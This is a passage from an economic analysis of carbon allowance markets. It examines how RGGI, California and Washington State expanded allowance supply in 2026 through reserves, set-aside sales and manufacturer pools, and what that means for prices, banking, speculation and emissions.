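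In a short statement on 8 May, the states responded that futures prices were above the levels at which the reserve releases allowances, and warned that a long period of high auction prices "may require renewed consideration of improvements" (RGGI, 2026). They also estimated that about 60 million allowances were in circulation beyond what plants needed to cover their emissions so far.

The statement added no allowances, but futures fell to $37.00, a third below their peak. Xpansiv attributes the fall to fear that the states would intervene, though the peak came four days before the statement, so part of the fall may have had other causes. A company that had bought futures for a million allowances at the peak would have been $18.65 million worse off.

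Traders concluded that the states had very few ways to lower prices in 2026, and futures climbed back to about $45 before the June auction. Xpansiv's analyst also doubted that the surplus would help much. He expected 44 million surplus allowances at the end of the year and thought companies would keep about 13 million of them as a safety margin.

### The June auction without a reserve

On 3 June the RGGI states sold 18,349,699 allowances at $35.00 each, a record at the time and almost twice the cost containment reserve's trigger price of $18.22. RGGI (2026) reported that bids above the trigger price exceeded the supply. The same condition had released 7.85 million extra allowances in March, but none were added in June because the reserve was empty.

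The bids allow a rough estimate of how much extra supply would have lowered the price. Bidders asked for about 44 million allowances, 2.4 times the number on sale, and the median bid, weighted by quantity, was $30.16, so they wanted about 22 million allowances at that price or above. With the same bids, another 3.7 million allowances would have lowered the clearing price by almost $5 (calculated), and a full reserve would have lowered it further. But if the states had saved the reserve for June, the companies that bought it in March would have had fewer allowances and would probably have bid for more.

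*A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* (Aton, 2026), published by E&E News, reported that the result relieved many of the programme's supporters, who had feared an even higher price. In the press release that gave the result, the states also said they would start considering "further targeted measures" to keep electricity affordable. Futures fell below $40, which Carbon Pulse's *RGGI Market* (2026) linked to both the result and the announcement. Since the two came out together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. By the end of June, futures were back at about $45.

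### Virginia's return

Virginia could rejoin RGGI so quickly because a law called HB 29 let the director of the state's environmental agency, DEQ, reinstate the old programme alone, without the usual procedure, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Rejoins RGGI*. Writing a regulation there typically takes 18 months or more, including public comment and a board's approval. Virginia's power plants have to cover only their emissions from July to December 2026, in a special compliance period.

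For those six months, Virginia has a budget of 11.48 million allowances and a reserve of 1.148 million. These raise the RGGI cap, but Virginia's return probably makes allowances scarcer. Xpansiv expects the state's plants to need more allowances than the state supplies, and it forecasts a surplus at the end of 2026 of 44 million allowances with Virginia and 50 million without it.

Suppose a third power company, Cedar, joins the market of Ash and Birch. The first two would emit 120 tons without cuts and have a cap of 100, and Ash's cheap cuts keep the price at $10. Cedar emits 60 tons, can cut only at $50 a ton, and brings 40 allowances with it:

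| | Before Cedar joins | After Cedar joins |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 100 | 140 |
| Emissions under the cap | 100 | 140 |
| Cedar's emissions outside the cap | 60 | 0 |
| Total emissions | 160 | 140 |
| Clearing price | $10 | $40 |

The three companies would emit 180 tons without cuts and have 140 allowances, so they must cut 40 tons. Ash can cut only 30, so Birch has to cut the other 10 at $40 a ton. Total emissions have fallen by 20 tons even though the cap has risen by 40.

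When a state leaves RGGI, as Virginia did at the end of 2023, the cap falls, but RGGI no longer limits emissions from that state's plants. Comparing caps from different years is therefore misleading unless they cover the same states.

Virginia's supply for 2027 is still uncertain. HB 29 also requires DEQ to adopt RGGI's new rules on the cap and the reserve before 1 January, and this second regulation will set the state's 2027 budget, according to ICAP.

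### Allowances from state accounts

The states' next measure was to sell allowances from set-aside accounts, where each state can keep some of its allowances for its own programmes instead of auctioning them. According to a footnote in RGGI's auction schedule, states may auction set-aside allowances from earlier years. The notice for the September auction lists allowances from nine different years, going back to 2012.

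Caiazza puts the number of set-aside allowances at about 3.5 million in September and 2.2 million in December. RGGI's own figures are roughly consistent with this. Excluding Virginia, the states offered 21.6 million allowances in September and scheduled 20.4 million for December, compared with 18.3 million in June, a combined increase of 5.3 million across the two auctions. This calculation assumes Virginia sells half its budget at each auction.

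Caiazza complains that the published information doesn't identify which states supplied September's extra allowances. However, most states' annual budgets can be worked out from the September notice, which gives the number of allowances each can withhold when prices are low, a tenth of its budget. Delaware offered exactly a quarter of its annual budget, as a state would if it auctioned the whole budget in four equal parts. Maryland offered 5.08 million allowances and New York 6.97 million, each well over a quarter of its budget. Together they offered about 2.3 million more than a quarter, so most of the extra allowances probably came from these two states.

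The set-aside allowances were part of existing caps. RGGI's *Allowance Distribution* states that the cap consists of all allowances the states issue, including those in set-aside accounts. Unlike sales from RGGI's reserve, sales of set-aside allowances do not create new allowances.

But selling an old allowance can still raise emissions. An allowance from 2012 belongs to the 2012 cap, and no power plant could use it while it sat in a state's account. The accounting rule for 2026 onwards does not count it in C, which includes only the caps from 2026, or in B, if B includes only the surplus that companies hold. Selling it therefore raises the limit on emissions from 2026 onwards by a ton. The sale adds a ton to the long-run total if the state would otherwise have retired the allowance, but makes no difference if the state would have released it later. The same problem arises when California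 sells old surplus allowances from its reserve.

The September auction cleared at $37.65, more than twice the trigger price, and Virginia's small reserve sold out. It was the first RGGI auction to raise over $1 billion, as Courtin and colleagues reported. The table shows the supply at each auction that year, in millions of allowances.

| Auction | Ten states' initial offering | Virginia's initial offering | Reserve | Clearing price |
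|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 18.2 | 0 | 7.9 | $24.99 |
| June | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | $35.00 |
| September | 21.6 | 5.7 | 1.1 | $37.65 |
| December (scheduled) | 20.4 | 5.7 | 0 | – |

RGGI's *News and Releases* page lists the notice for the auction on 2 December but no result yet.

The September price was higher than in June even though the states sold over 50% more allowances. The extra supply may still have had an effect, because Virginia's companies were now buying too. cCarbon, which sells market forecasts, attributes a recent fall in prices to the set-aside allowances in its *Updated RGGI Third Program Review Demand Supply Outlook* (2026), and estimates that they will make the surplus last about a year longer. That is surprising, since 5.7 million allowances cover only about 24 days of the ten states' 2025 emissions (calculated). It is possible only if the surplus would otherwise have run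 out by a small margin.

The states have few allowances left to sell in this way. According to Caiazza, RGGI's market monitor expects 4 to 6 million allowances to remain in set-aside accounts after the compliance deadline in March 2027, and it is unclear how many of them the states could legally auction.

### Why supply grew in 2026

In 2026, a price rule, a change in membership and a decision officials made during the year each increased RGGI's supply of allowances, with quite different effects on emissions.

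| Reason | Allowances | Who decided | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve sales at high prices | 9.0 million | The states, in earlier rules | Plants can emit 9.0 million tons more |
| Virginia's return | 11.5 million | Virginia, in 2026 | Plants that had no limit now have one |
| Set-aside sales | About 5.7 million, if December's sell | The states, during 2026 | Plants can emit up to 5.7 million tons more, depending on what the states would have done with the allowances |

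(Virginia's reserve allowances are in the first row, because the price rule released them.)

The total of 26.2 million added allowances overstates how much the states loosened the market. Almost half of them came with Virginia's participation, which raised the need for allowances by even more. Over the whole year, the price rule supplied most of the rest, nearly all of it in March. After that, the rule released only 1.1 million allowances, while officials added about five times as many from set-aside accounts.

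### California's 118.3 million allowances

Officials in California faced low prices. According to S&P Global's *Platts Energy Transition Highlights* (2026), the February 2026 auction cleared at the floor price of $27.94 and offered more allowances than any auction since November 2023. Some of these allowances had gone unsold in May 2025, when legal and regulatory challenges were also weighing on the market.

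In January, CARB's staff proposed removing 118.3 million allowances from the budgets for 2027 to 2030. In April they revised the proposal to put the same number into the pool for manufacturers, which CARB can use at any allowance price. The board adopted this version in May.

Whether the pool lies above the cap depends on which cap one means. The old budgets for 2027 to 2030 add up to about 882 million allowances (calculated from ICAP's figures for the annual caps):

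| Rules for 2027–2030 | Budgets | Manufacturers' pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 882 million | 0 | 882 million |
| January proposal | 764 million | 0 | 764 million |
| Final rule, if CARB issues none of the pool | 764 million | 0 | 764 million |
| Final rule, if CARB issues the whole pool | 764 million | 118 million | 882 million |

The Los Angeles Times described the pool as above the cap, which is right if the cap means the new budgets, though total supply will be no higher than under the old rule. The new budgets are the better standard for judging whether California meets its climate targets. CARB says its planned budgets match the state's 2030 target. If they do, issuing 118 million allowances on top of them allows more emissions than the target does, unless firms leave those allowances unused or offsets and banked allowances matter less than expected.

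The new rules reduce the budgets for 2027 to 2045 by about a billion allowances. The pool could offset around 12% of that reduction, which is enough to offset the entire cut that staff had proposed for the years up to 2030.

The pool's allowances raise the total emissions the cap permits, even though factories have to invest in cleaner production to receive them. Suppose a cement maker installs equipment that cuts its emissions by 100,000 tons, and CARB rewards it with 50,000 allowances from the pool. The company now has 150,000 allowances to spare. If it sells them, other firms can emit 150,000 tons more, so total emissions end up 50,000 tons higher than if CARB had issued no allowances. The investment makes it cheaper to stay within the cap, but officials would have to remove allowances to make the cap stricter.

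The result would be different if there were so many allowances that nobody needed the extra ones. At the floor price, a factory that receives free allowances may buy fewer at auction, leaving the state with more unsold allowances. The state would lose revenue, and total emissions might not change for some time. But California can offer unsold allowances again when prices recover, so this could be only a delay. At the August auction price, the pool is worth about $3.8 billion (calculated).

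The pool should make allowances cheaper than they would have been under the January proposal, because firms know that more allowances may be available. How much cheaper depends largely on the bank of unused allowances, which by Cullenward's estimate is more than three times the size of the pool. With that many spare allowances already in the market, another 118 million may not change prices much. Prices rose after the board's decision, from $28.81 at the May auction to $32.48 at the August auction. But the same amendments cut the budgets after 2030, which would raise prices, so these two auctions can't show the effect of the pool.

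The case for helping manufacturers is reasonable. CARB's staff warned in January that excessive costs could drive production out of California. If a cement plant closes and a plant in another state makes the cement instead, California's emissions fall without helping the climate. Paying the plant to install cleaner equipment could prevent this. But the state could have used money from allowance auctions and left the 118.3 million allowances out of the market. Using allowances avoids taking money from other programmes but loosens the cap.

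### Whether a reserve prevents improvised changes

Pizer thought that a government facing very high costs would probably abandon a strict target. A reserve with known rules might prevent this by releasing more permits before officials feel they have to improvise. The events of 2026 are some evidence for this, but they cover only two programmes in one year, and nobody knows what officials would have done without a reserve.

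The order of events in RGGI fits the argument. The states started looking for further measures only after the reserve had run out and futures had risen to three times the trigger price. An empty reserve alone had not been enough in 2024, when the price rose to about 60% above the trigger and the states added no extra supply. This suggests that officials can tolerate prices somewhat above the trigger, but not twice the trigger.

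It is less clear that the improvised measure was worse than the rule. In 2026 the reserve released 9.0 million allowances, all on top of the base cap, while the set-aside sales will release about 5.7 million from existing caps. The reserve's advantage is that companies knew its size and trigger price before the year began. They could not have known in January that RGGI would hold a September sale of allowances from 2012, or that a statement in May would be followed by a sharp fall in futures.

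Such surprises can also weaken the incentive to cut emissions. A power company that expects the states to add allowances whenever the price is high may not make an investment that pays off only if allowances cost $45. Demand for allowances then stays high, which increases the pressure on the states to intervene again.

The trigger price can even encourage officials to intervene. In their May statement, the states pointed out that futures were above the thresholds for releasing allowances, treating the trigger as a standard for judging whether the price was too high. The 2026 trigger was $18.22, but the reserve was too small to hold the price there even at the first auction, which cleared at $24.99. A reserve with a higher trigger might have lasted longer, and officials would have had less reason to treat a price of $30 as a failure.

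Unlike a reserve, a price ceiling with unlimited sales cannot run out of allowances. California has both such a ceiling and a full reserve, yet its officials loosened the January plan for allowance supply when allowances cost less than a third of the ceiling price. A price rule can protect a cap from pressure caused by high prices, at least while allowances remain available, but not when an industry wants help for other reasons or when officials can hand out allowances without waiting for the price to rise.

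A law could separately require officials to subtract from a later budget any allowances they add, as California will do for offsets, or forbid them to issue any beyond the budgets and the reserve. A legislature could still repeal either rule, as California did with the duty to replace emissions from ceiling sales. But officials would have to change the law openly before they could loosen the cap.

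## How banking and speculation change the effect of extra allowances

RGGI's extra allowances raised the limit on emissions, but a company can bank an extra allowance and emit the ton years after the states sold it, which lowers prices in the meantime. Banking also gives traders a reason to buy up a reserve before any power plant needs it.

### A release that firms use, bank or lose

Suppose Ash and Birch have a cap of 100 tons in the first year and 80 in the second. They can bank allowances but can't borrow from the second year. In this version their costs rise gradually, so the first ton they cut in a year costs $1, the second $2, and so on. Without cuts they would emit 120 tons a year, or 160 in the first year if there is a boom. The regulator releases 10 extra allowances in the first year. Leaving out interest, the results are:

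| Case | Emissions, year 1 | Emissions, year 2 | Total | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, no release | 100 | 80 | 180 | $60 | $40 |
| Boom, with release | 110 | 80 | 190 | $50 | $40 |
| No boom, no release | 90 | 90 | 180 | $30 | $30 |
| No boom, with release | 95 | 95 | 190 | $25 | $25 |
| No boom, release cancelled as firms expected | 90 | 90 | 180 | $30 | $30 |
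| No boom, release cancelled by surprise | 95 | 85 | 180 | $25 | $35 |

In the boom, allowances cost more in the first year than in the second, so firms bank none and emit all 10 extra tons in the first year. Without a boom, firms expect the tighter cap and bank allowances until the price is the same in both years. The release then lowers the price by $5 in both years, and firms emit half of the extra tons in each.

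In the last two rows, the regulator cancels the release by cutting the second cap to 70. If the firms expect this, they bank all 10 extra allowances, and the release changes neither prices nor emissions. If they don't expect it, they emit 5 tons earlier than they otherwise would, and the price falls and then jumps. A release therefore lowers prices only if firms believe the regulator won't cancel it.

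Futures prices help to show which case applies. People who bank allowances want a return on their money, so allowances for later delivery normally cost more. But in July 2026, Xpansiv reported that RGGI allowances for delivery in December 2026 cost $3 more than those for December 2027, and took this as a sign that traders expected a shortage at the end of 2026. RGGI therefore resembled the boom case, and plants would probably use most of any allowances the states added that autumn for emissions up to the end of 2026, rather than bank them.

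The further ahead firms plan, the less releasing extra allowances lowers the price. *Unintended Consequences of Price Controls* (Stocking, 2010; journal version 2012), a US Congressional Budget Office working paper, considers a hypothetical national programme that issues 130 billion allowances over 40 years. If firms planned over all 40 years, releasing 400 million more allowances would lower the price by about 0.6%. If they planned only three years ahead, the same release could lower it by nearly 25%.

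### Why traders may empty a reserve early

Suppose a regulator will sell up to 10 reserve allowances at $25, and everyone expects an allowance to cost $35 next year. At 5% interest, buying one now and holding it for a year costs $26.25, which leaves a profit of $8.75. Traders would buy the whole reserve this year even if no firm needed the allowances yet, and none would be left for anyone who waited for the price to reach $35.

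Economists call this a speculative attack. Stocking explains that traders who expect a government's stock to run out buy at the official price and sell once the market price has risen above it. Price floors have the same weakness. In 1992 the British government was buying pounds to support the currency's exchange rate. Traders sold pounds because they believed the government would have to stop buying, and they made billions when it did.

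Such a run requires several conditions:

- The reserve is limited, and traders doubt that it can hold the price.
- Buyers can bank the allowances or resell them.
- The expected price exceeds the trigger by more than the cost of holding an allowance.

Stocking therefore expects no speculative attack on a price ceiling if the government can create unlimited allowances. This holds as long as traders expect the ceiling to last. If they thought the government might raise or abolish it, they would have a reason to stockpile allowances, as Murray and colleagues feared. California prevents this by letting firms buy only as many allowances at the ceiling price as they owe.

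The method of sale determines who profits from a run on a reserve. In California's reserve, a buyer pays the fixed tier price and keeps any later gain. In RGGI's auctions, traders who expected a price of $35 in a year would bid up to about $33 now, and every winning bidder pays the clearing price. RGGI's reserve would still sell out early, but the states would receive most of the expected gain.

RGGI's reserve sold out at the first auction of the year in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Ordinary demand is enough to explain the last two sellouts, even though the pattern looks like a run, because the market price was already well above the trigger before those auctions. A run should also leave more allowances banked. According to Potomac Economics, the surplus fell from 70 million to 62 million during 2024, and it fell again in 2025.

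The 2014 and 2015 releases fit stockpiling better, because firms emptied the reserve even though they already had a large surplus. But the firms may have been saving allowances for their own plants, so these purchases don't prove that anyone was speculating.

A reserve without clear rules can also make prices rise faster. In the 1960s the American government held gold that it might sell to lower the price, but it didn't specify when. According to Stocking, this uncertainty made people want a higher return for holding gold, so its price rose faster. In 2026 the RGGI states talked of further measures without specifying them, which may have made allowances riskier to hold in the same way, though nobody has measured this.

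### Buying at the ceiling to lower the price

Stocking was mainly concerned that firms might buy allowances at the ceiling price even when allowances cost less elsewhere. Each purchase at the ceiling adds to supply, which lowers the price of every other allowance the firms need.

In his example, the market price is $24 and the ceiling is $30. A few large firms with 5% of emissions need 1.25 billion allowances over five years. They buy 125 million of them at the ceiling, which costs $750 million more than buying them in the market. But the extra supply lowers the market price by about $1, which saves them over $1.1 billion on the other allowances they need (calculated). Their net gain is between $255 million and $378 million. Firms that did not take part gain more relative to their size, so each firm would rather let others make the purchase.

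The scheme pays only if the firms taking part are large enough. Their share of demand must exceed

|ε| × (ceiling − price) / (price × (1 − |ε_d|))

where ε is the percentage change in the whole market's demand when the price rises by 1%, and ε_d is the same for the firms taking part. Stocking uses −0.12 and −0.10. With a ceiling of $30, the minimum share is about 3% at a market price of $24 and 13% at $15.

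Such a scheme could in principle work in California, because CARB offers a reserve sale every September whatever the market price. At August 2026 prices, the formula gives a minimum share of about 13% (calculated). The real share is probably larger, because California's firms have a large bank and can plan far ahead, which makes their demand more responsive to price. The price floor also limits how much the scheme could save them. No firm has ever bought from the reserve. In RGGI the scheme would hardly work, because the states open their reserve only when bids exceed the trigger price. Potomac Economics found no material evidence of manipulation in the March 2026 auction.

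An honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose bad news about costs would push the price to $38 without a ceiling, so firms buy extra allowances at the $30 ceiling. If the news turns out to be wrong, those allowances remain in the market, and the price falls further than it would have if nobody had heard the news. Stocking suggests that the government could buy allowances back when prices fall. RGGI's deductions for banked allowances did something similar, but only years later.

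### A forecast of prices at the floor or the ceiling

The need for a reserve depends on how far emissions differ from the forecast. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, estimated this for California using only information available before its market opened. Three of them had advised CARB on the market's design.

They took annual data from 1990 to 2010 on seven variables, including the size of the state's economy, petrol prices, miles driven and electricity generation. They used a statistical model of how these variables had moved together to generate 1,000 possible futures for 2013 to 2020. For each future, they subtracted a randomly drawn amount for emissions reductions that would happen at any allowance price, such as those from renewable energy mandates and vehicle standards. They also allowed for offsets and changes in electricity imports. Finally,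 they estimated how much more firms and households would cut emissions as the allowance price rose.

In a draft of the paper, Borenstein and colleagues put expected total emissions over the eight years at 2,463 million tons, before subtracting those reductions. California planned to issue 2,509 million allowances, so the cap was above expected emissions from the start. The uncertainty was large, with a standard deviation of 183 million tons. In both 1997–2001 and 2007–2011, emissions had changed by as much as the cap would fall over the eight years.

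The draft gives these chances for where the price would end up:

| Outcome for 2013–2020 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| At or very near the floor | 95% |
| Between the floor and the reserve's lowest price | Less than 1% |
| Within the reserve's price range or above it | 4% |

A price between the floor and the ceiling is so unlikely because a higher price changes emissions much less than a recession or a boom does. Other policies had also already required many of the cuts that a price might have encouraged, and CARB expected 63% of reductions to come from those policies. For a version of the programme running to 2030 with a much tighter cap, the draft found the floor and the ceiling more evenly likely, but still gave only a 20% chance of a price between them.

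The forecast for the first eight years held up well. Prices stayed at or close to the floor for the first five years, and the reserve sold nothing through 2020. We can't tell from one outcome whether the chance was 95% or, say, 70%, but the outcome does support the view that the cap was loose. In the model, the programme ended in 2020. When the state extended it, firms could keep their surplus for later years, which is partly why California's bank is now so large.

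Prices since then have often been between the floor and the reserve, as in November 2023, when they reached three-quarters of the tier 1 price. The longer forecast could still be right, because it concerns where the price finally settles. Borenstein and colleagues explain that until then, the price should be an average of the possible final prices, weighted by their probabilities and discounted for interest. If the only possible final prices were the floor and tier 1, the August 2026 price would imply a 12% chance of reaching tier 1 (calculated by assuming that traders want a return equal to the yearly rise in both prices).

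Borenstein and colleagues thought other carbon markets probably work similarly. If so, firms will usually buy either none of a reserve or all of it. RGGI's record fits this. Over thirteen years, firms left its reserve untouched in six, emptied it in five and bought part of it in only two.

### Who holds RGGI's allowances

Potomac divides the companies in RGGI's market into investors, some of which also own power plants, and power companies that buy allowances mainly to cover their own emissions. The table gives each group's holdings in millions of allowances. The June 2026 figures are Potomac's, as reported by Caiazza, and divide allowances by purpose instead of by type of company.

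| Date | In circulation | Surplus | Held for compliance | Held by investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 278 | 70 | 205 | 73 |
| End of 2024 | 145 | 62 | 79 | 65 |
| End of 2025 | 175 | 48 | 135 | 40 |
| June 2026 | 178 | – | 141 | 37 |

The number of allowances in circulation is a poor measure of scarcity, because plants already owe most of them for past emissions. That number fell by almost half in 2024 because plants surrendered 207 million allowances to settle the previous compliance period. The surplus is the number in circulation minus everything plants owe.

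In May 2026 the states put the surplus at about 60 million allowances, close to Potomac's figure for the end of 2024 but well above its 48 million for the end of 2025. The March 2026 auction added 26 million allowances, and plants emit roughly 21.5 million tons a quarter, so the surplus would have been about 53 million at the end of March (calculated). The remaining gap may reflect a different date or method.

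Investors without power plants bought 42% of the allowances auctioned in 2025, up from 33% in 2024, but Potomac Economics found that they kept few of them. Their holdings fell from 41 million to 4 million over the year, mostly through sales to power companies. Many power companies buy futures for December, and investors can supply the allowances when those contracts fall due. So an allowance that an investor buys in March won't necessarily stay out of use for long.

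However, one firm owned nearly all the allowances that investors still held at the end of 2025. Power companies buying for their own emissions had only 11 million more allowances than they owed, so about three-quarters of the surplus belonged to investors (calculated). Potomac examined the holdings and found no evidence that hoarding was a significant concern. It also noted that a large surplus makes hoarding harder, but this protection weakens as the surplus shrinks.

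Prices rose above $28 in November 2025, a month when they are usually stable. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update Dec 2025* (2025) reported speculation that several traders who had sold December futures were struggling to find allowances to deliver. Such a squeeze is plausible but unproven. Potomac found that four firms held over half of these positions on average during the year, but it found no anti-competitive conduct.

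### Whether the releases raised emissions

The allowances RGGI released are much easier to count than the emissions they caused. Potomac wrote that the surplus at the end of 2025 would have been smaller without that year's release of 8.1 million allowances. This assumes that plants would have emitted the same amount anyway, so the whole release was banked. If the surplus would have been the same without the release, the whole release allowed extra emissions. Probably some of the release was banked and the rest allowed extra emissions.

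Tracing allowances by serial number would not show whether the release raised emissions, because a company that surrenders an allowance from the reserve can keep an ordinary one for later. Plants also had enough allowances for 2025 without the release. The 2025 cap was 66.6 million allowances after the deduction for old surpluses, and the surplus at the start of the year was 62 million. Together these came to about 129 million allowances, and plants emitted about 86 million tons. The release could therefore affect that year's emissions only by making allowances cheaper.

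Suppose allowances would have cost 20% more in 2025 without the release. Stocking expected a 1% price increase to reduce power companies' demand for allowances by between 0.10% and 0.27%. By this rough calculation, plants would have emitted between 1.7 million and 4.6 million tons less without the release, which suggests they used only part of it that year and banked the rest. The estimate depends on the assumed 20% and on Stocking's range, which is for a national programme.

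A better estimate would need a model of the region's power system with and without the release, and it would have to separate the release from several other influences:

- **Demand and fuel prices.** Emissions rose from about 82 million tons in 2024 to 86 million in 2025, although the average auction price also rose, by 8%. Cheaper allowances therefore can't explain the increase, but hotter weather, more demand for electricity or a change in gas prices could.
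- **Politics.** In April 2025, allowances fell from $23 to $16.50 within days of a presidential order against state climate laws, and then recovered. This was a larger movement than the release is likely to have caused.
- **Imported electricity.** Cheaper allowances help plants in RGGI compete with plants in neighbouring states that need none. If a gas plant in New York emits 0.4 tons to replace imported coal power that would have emitted 1 ton, RGGI's emissions rise while total emissions fall (an invented example).
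- **Other policies.** A state that requires more wind and solar power reduces the need for allowances. The surplus then grows, and it is hard to tell how much of it came from the reserve.

These problems affect estimates for a single year more than the long-run total. If the cap remains binding and the states never take the allowances back, plants will eventually emit about one more ton for each allowance released. Another deduction could still prevent this for allowances released since 2021. But the next review may not start until 2028, and plants may have used many of them by then.

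## Price limits in Washington State, New Zealand and European carbon markets

Washington State copied most of the design of California's reserve, and firms have bought nearly all the allowances in Washington's version. The state's record, unlike California's, shows how a reserve works in use when its allowances come from under the cap. New Zealand and the European Union (EU) mainly add evidence on how readily governments change price limits they have set.

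### Washington's reserve in use

Washington's market opened in 2023 under the Department of Ecology. At the start, the department filled its price containment reserve with 5% of the allowance budgets for 2023 to 2030, as the Washington Administrative Code's *Allowance price containment reserve account* required. That was 18.64 million allowances, which implies budgets averaging about 47 million tons a year, less than a fifth of California's for 2026 (calculated). Washington took its initial tier prices from California's and raises them by the same formula. Its tier 1 price for 2026 is $65.26, five cents less than California's. As in California, only firms with emissions to cover may buy from the reserve.

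The department holds a reserve sale after any quarterly auction that clears at or above the tier 1 price, and another each year before the compliance deadline. Washington spread its reserve over four years and divided each year's share among the sales that might still take place, whereas California offers its whole reserve at every sale. Unsold allowances carried over to the next sale.

The figures for 2023 come from RTO Insider's *Wash. Raises $62.5M from Cap-and-trade Reserve Auction* and *Washington’s 2nd Cap-and-trade Reserve Auction Raises $259.5M*, and the later ones come from the department. The quantity for the first sale is calculated from its revenue.

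| Reserve sale | Offered | Sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million | Half at $51.90, half at about $66.70 |
| November 2023 | 5.00 million | 5.00 million | $51.90 |
| October 2024 | 2.98 million | 1.02 million | $56.16 |
| October 2025 | 3.64 million | 3.64 million | $60.43 |
| Late 2025 | 3.64 million | 3.64 million | $60.43 |
| February 2026 | 3.64 million | 3.64 million | $60.43 |
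| May 2026 | 0.13 million | 0.13 million | $65.26 |

(The late 2025 sale must have sold out, because any leftovers would have made the February sale larger. The February 2026 sale still used the 2025 tier 1 price.)

In under three years, firms paid about $1.05 billion for 97% of a reserve that the Washington Department of Ecology had filled with allowances from eight years of budgets (calculated). They left allowances unsold only in October 2024, when they bought about a third of those offered, according to the department's *APCR Auction #3 October 2024 Public Proceeds Report* (2024). The rules required that sale before the compliance deadline, whatever the market price.

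Demand was far stronger a year later. Firms bid for 4.2 times the allowances on offer in October 2025, according to the Washington Department of Ecology (2025), and 7.2 times in February 2026, according to its *APCR Auction #6 February 2026 Summary Report* (2026). These ratios may exaggerate the shortage, since a firm that expects to receive only part of its bid has a reason to ask for more than it needs. But by May the department had only 129,262 allowances to offer, and its *APCR Auction #7 May 2026 Public Proceeds Report* (2026) shows that firms bought them all.

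These allowances were all already in the budgets, so the sales changed when firms can emit but didn't raise the total for 2023 to 2030. Somewhat less than half of the reserve came from the budgets for 2027 to 2030, and firms may use those allowances to cover emissions from 2023 to 2026. This raised the limit for the first four years by that amount and left less for the next four.

The department also made the reserve cheaper after its first use. In August 2023 it sold half the allowances at each of the two tier prices. From November it sold all of them at the tier 1 price, which lowered the average price by about 12% (calculated). It later moved a million allowances from the 2026 share to 2024. The Washington Department of Ecology explained in *Changes to APCR Allowance Schedule* (2023) that firms needed enough allowances "at a sustainable cost". It expected to link the market with California's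 and Québec's, so it treated the reserve as a way to limit prices until then.

### A lower ceiling and a reserve borrowed from the 2030s

In April 2025, when more than half of the reserve was still unsold, Washington's legislature passed a law that loosened the price limits further. It lowered the price ceiling, brought forward reserve contributions planned for later years and slowed the decline of the cap.

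Washington's price ceiling was $94.85 in 2025, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *2025 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Tier Price* (2024). The usual formula would have raised it to about $102 in 2026 (calculated), but the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1975* (2025) set it at $80 for 2026 and 2027. The bill also removed the requirement that the ceiling be high enough to encourage investment in further emission cuts. The department plans to set the tier 2 reserve price halfway between tier 1 and the ceiling. With 3% inflation, tier 1 would be about $70 in 2027 and tier 2 about $75, so all three prices would be within about $10 of each other.

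The same law requires the Washington Department of Ecology to make available by 2030 all the allowances it would have put into the reserve up to 2040. The department's *Details related to planned implementation of House Bill 1975 (2025)* (2026) describes a plan to add 14.08 million allowances to the reserve in 2027, almost 13 million of them from the budgets for 2031 to 2040. Firms have until 1 November 2027 to cover their emissions from 2023 to 2026, so a refinery could cover a ton it emitted in 2023 with an allowance from the 2040 budget.

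This is the borrowing from future caps that Murray and colleagues had in mind, and it leaves the total through 2040 unchanged. But a reserve can use each future budget only once. The new law limits contributions from the 2027 to 2040 budgets to 5%, the share the department has taken or plans to take. If firms bought all 14.08 million allowances in 2027, Washington could add no more to its reserve from those budgets, however high prices rose in the 2030s.

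The slower cap does add to the total. The law gives covered firms until 31 December, instead of 1 January, to reach the state's limits for 2030, 2040 and 2050. The later deadlines make the yearly budgets larger, including those for past years. In December 2026 the department plans to auction 5.57 million new allowances from the 2023 to 2026 budgets, about twice as many as it sold in September. These allowances belong to C, the base caps, in the accounting rule, and their release doesn't depend on a price trigger. The department was due on 23 September to adopt the rule making these changes, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ecology Proposes Linkage to Connect Washington, California, and Québec Carbon Markets* (2026).

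### The replacement duty that Washington kept

The department sells price ceiling units only when the reserve is empty, and only to firms that are short of allowances, as in California. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Price ceiling unit sales* (2022), a firm must request the sale at least ten days before the deadline and submit accounts showing its shortage.

Such a sale can take place only at the end of a compliance period, so the first could be in October 2027. Until then, firms can bid more than $80 at auction. A firm that expected to buy units at $80 in 2027 would have little reason to bid more, but it can't be sure of getting them, because the department may not sell any units while the reserve still holds allowances.

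Washington must spend the revenue from price ceiling units on emission cuts of at least one ton per unit, under much the same conditions as California's old rule. The 2025 law left this replacement duty in place, although California repealed its own the same year.

The lower ceiling makes this duty harder to fulfil. Suppose firms bought a million units and replacement cuts cost $90 a ton. At a ceiling of $102, the revenue would pay for every ton, with $12 million left over. At $80, it would pay for only about 889,000 tons, and the state would have to find another $10 million or leave 111,000 tons of emissions without a matching reduction. The legislature kept the duty when it lowered the ceiling, but the law provides no other money to cover such a shortfall.

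Nobody has bought a price ceiling unit, so Washington's duty remains as untested as California's was. Before firms could buy one, they would have to buy every allowance in the enlarged reserve, which looks unlikely at current prices.

### Why Washington's price fell in 2026

The March 2026 auction cleared at the tier 1 price of $65.26, according to the Washington Department of Ecology (2026). The June auction cleared 70 cents lower. Jones (2026) reported in *Washington Cap-and-Invest sees lowest prices in years following linkage agreement* that the price dropped to $39.50 in September.

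The original reserve can't have caused this fall, since firms had already bought nearly all of it and the department held no reserve sale between June and September. Jones thinks the likely cause was the linkage agreement that Washington, California and Québec signed on 25 June. She works for the Environmental Defense Fund, which supports linkage, but the order of events favors her explanation. The department had published its plans for the new allowances in April, and the price was still $64.56 at the June auction. After that auction, the department moved the sale of the 5.57 million allowances forward from 2027 to December 2026, which may have added to the fall.

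Washington, California and Québec aim to link their markets by November 2027. Washington's firms could then buy allowances from California, where the August auction cleared at $32.48. By Cullenward's estimate, the bank of unused allowances in California and Québec's market was about 379 million at the end of 2024, equal to eight years of Washington's average budget. Access to that many allowances would limit Washington's price far more than a reserve of 14 million would.

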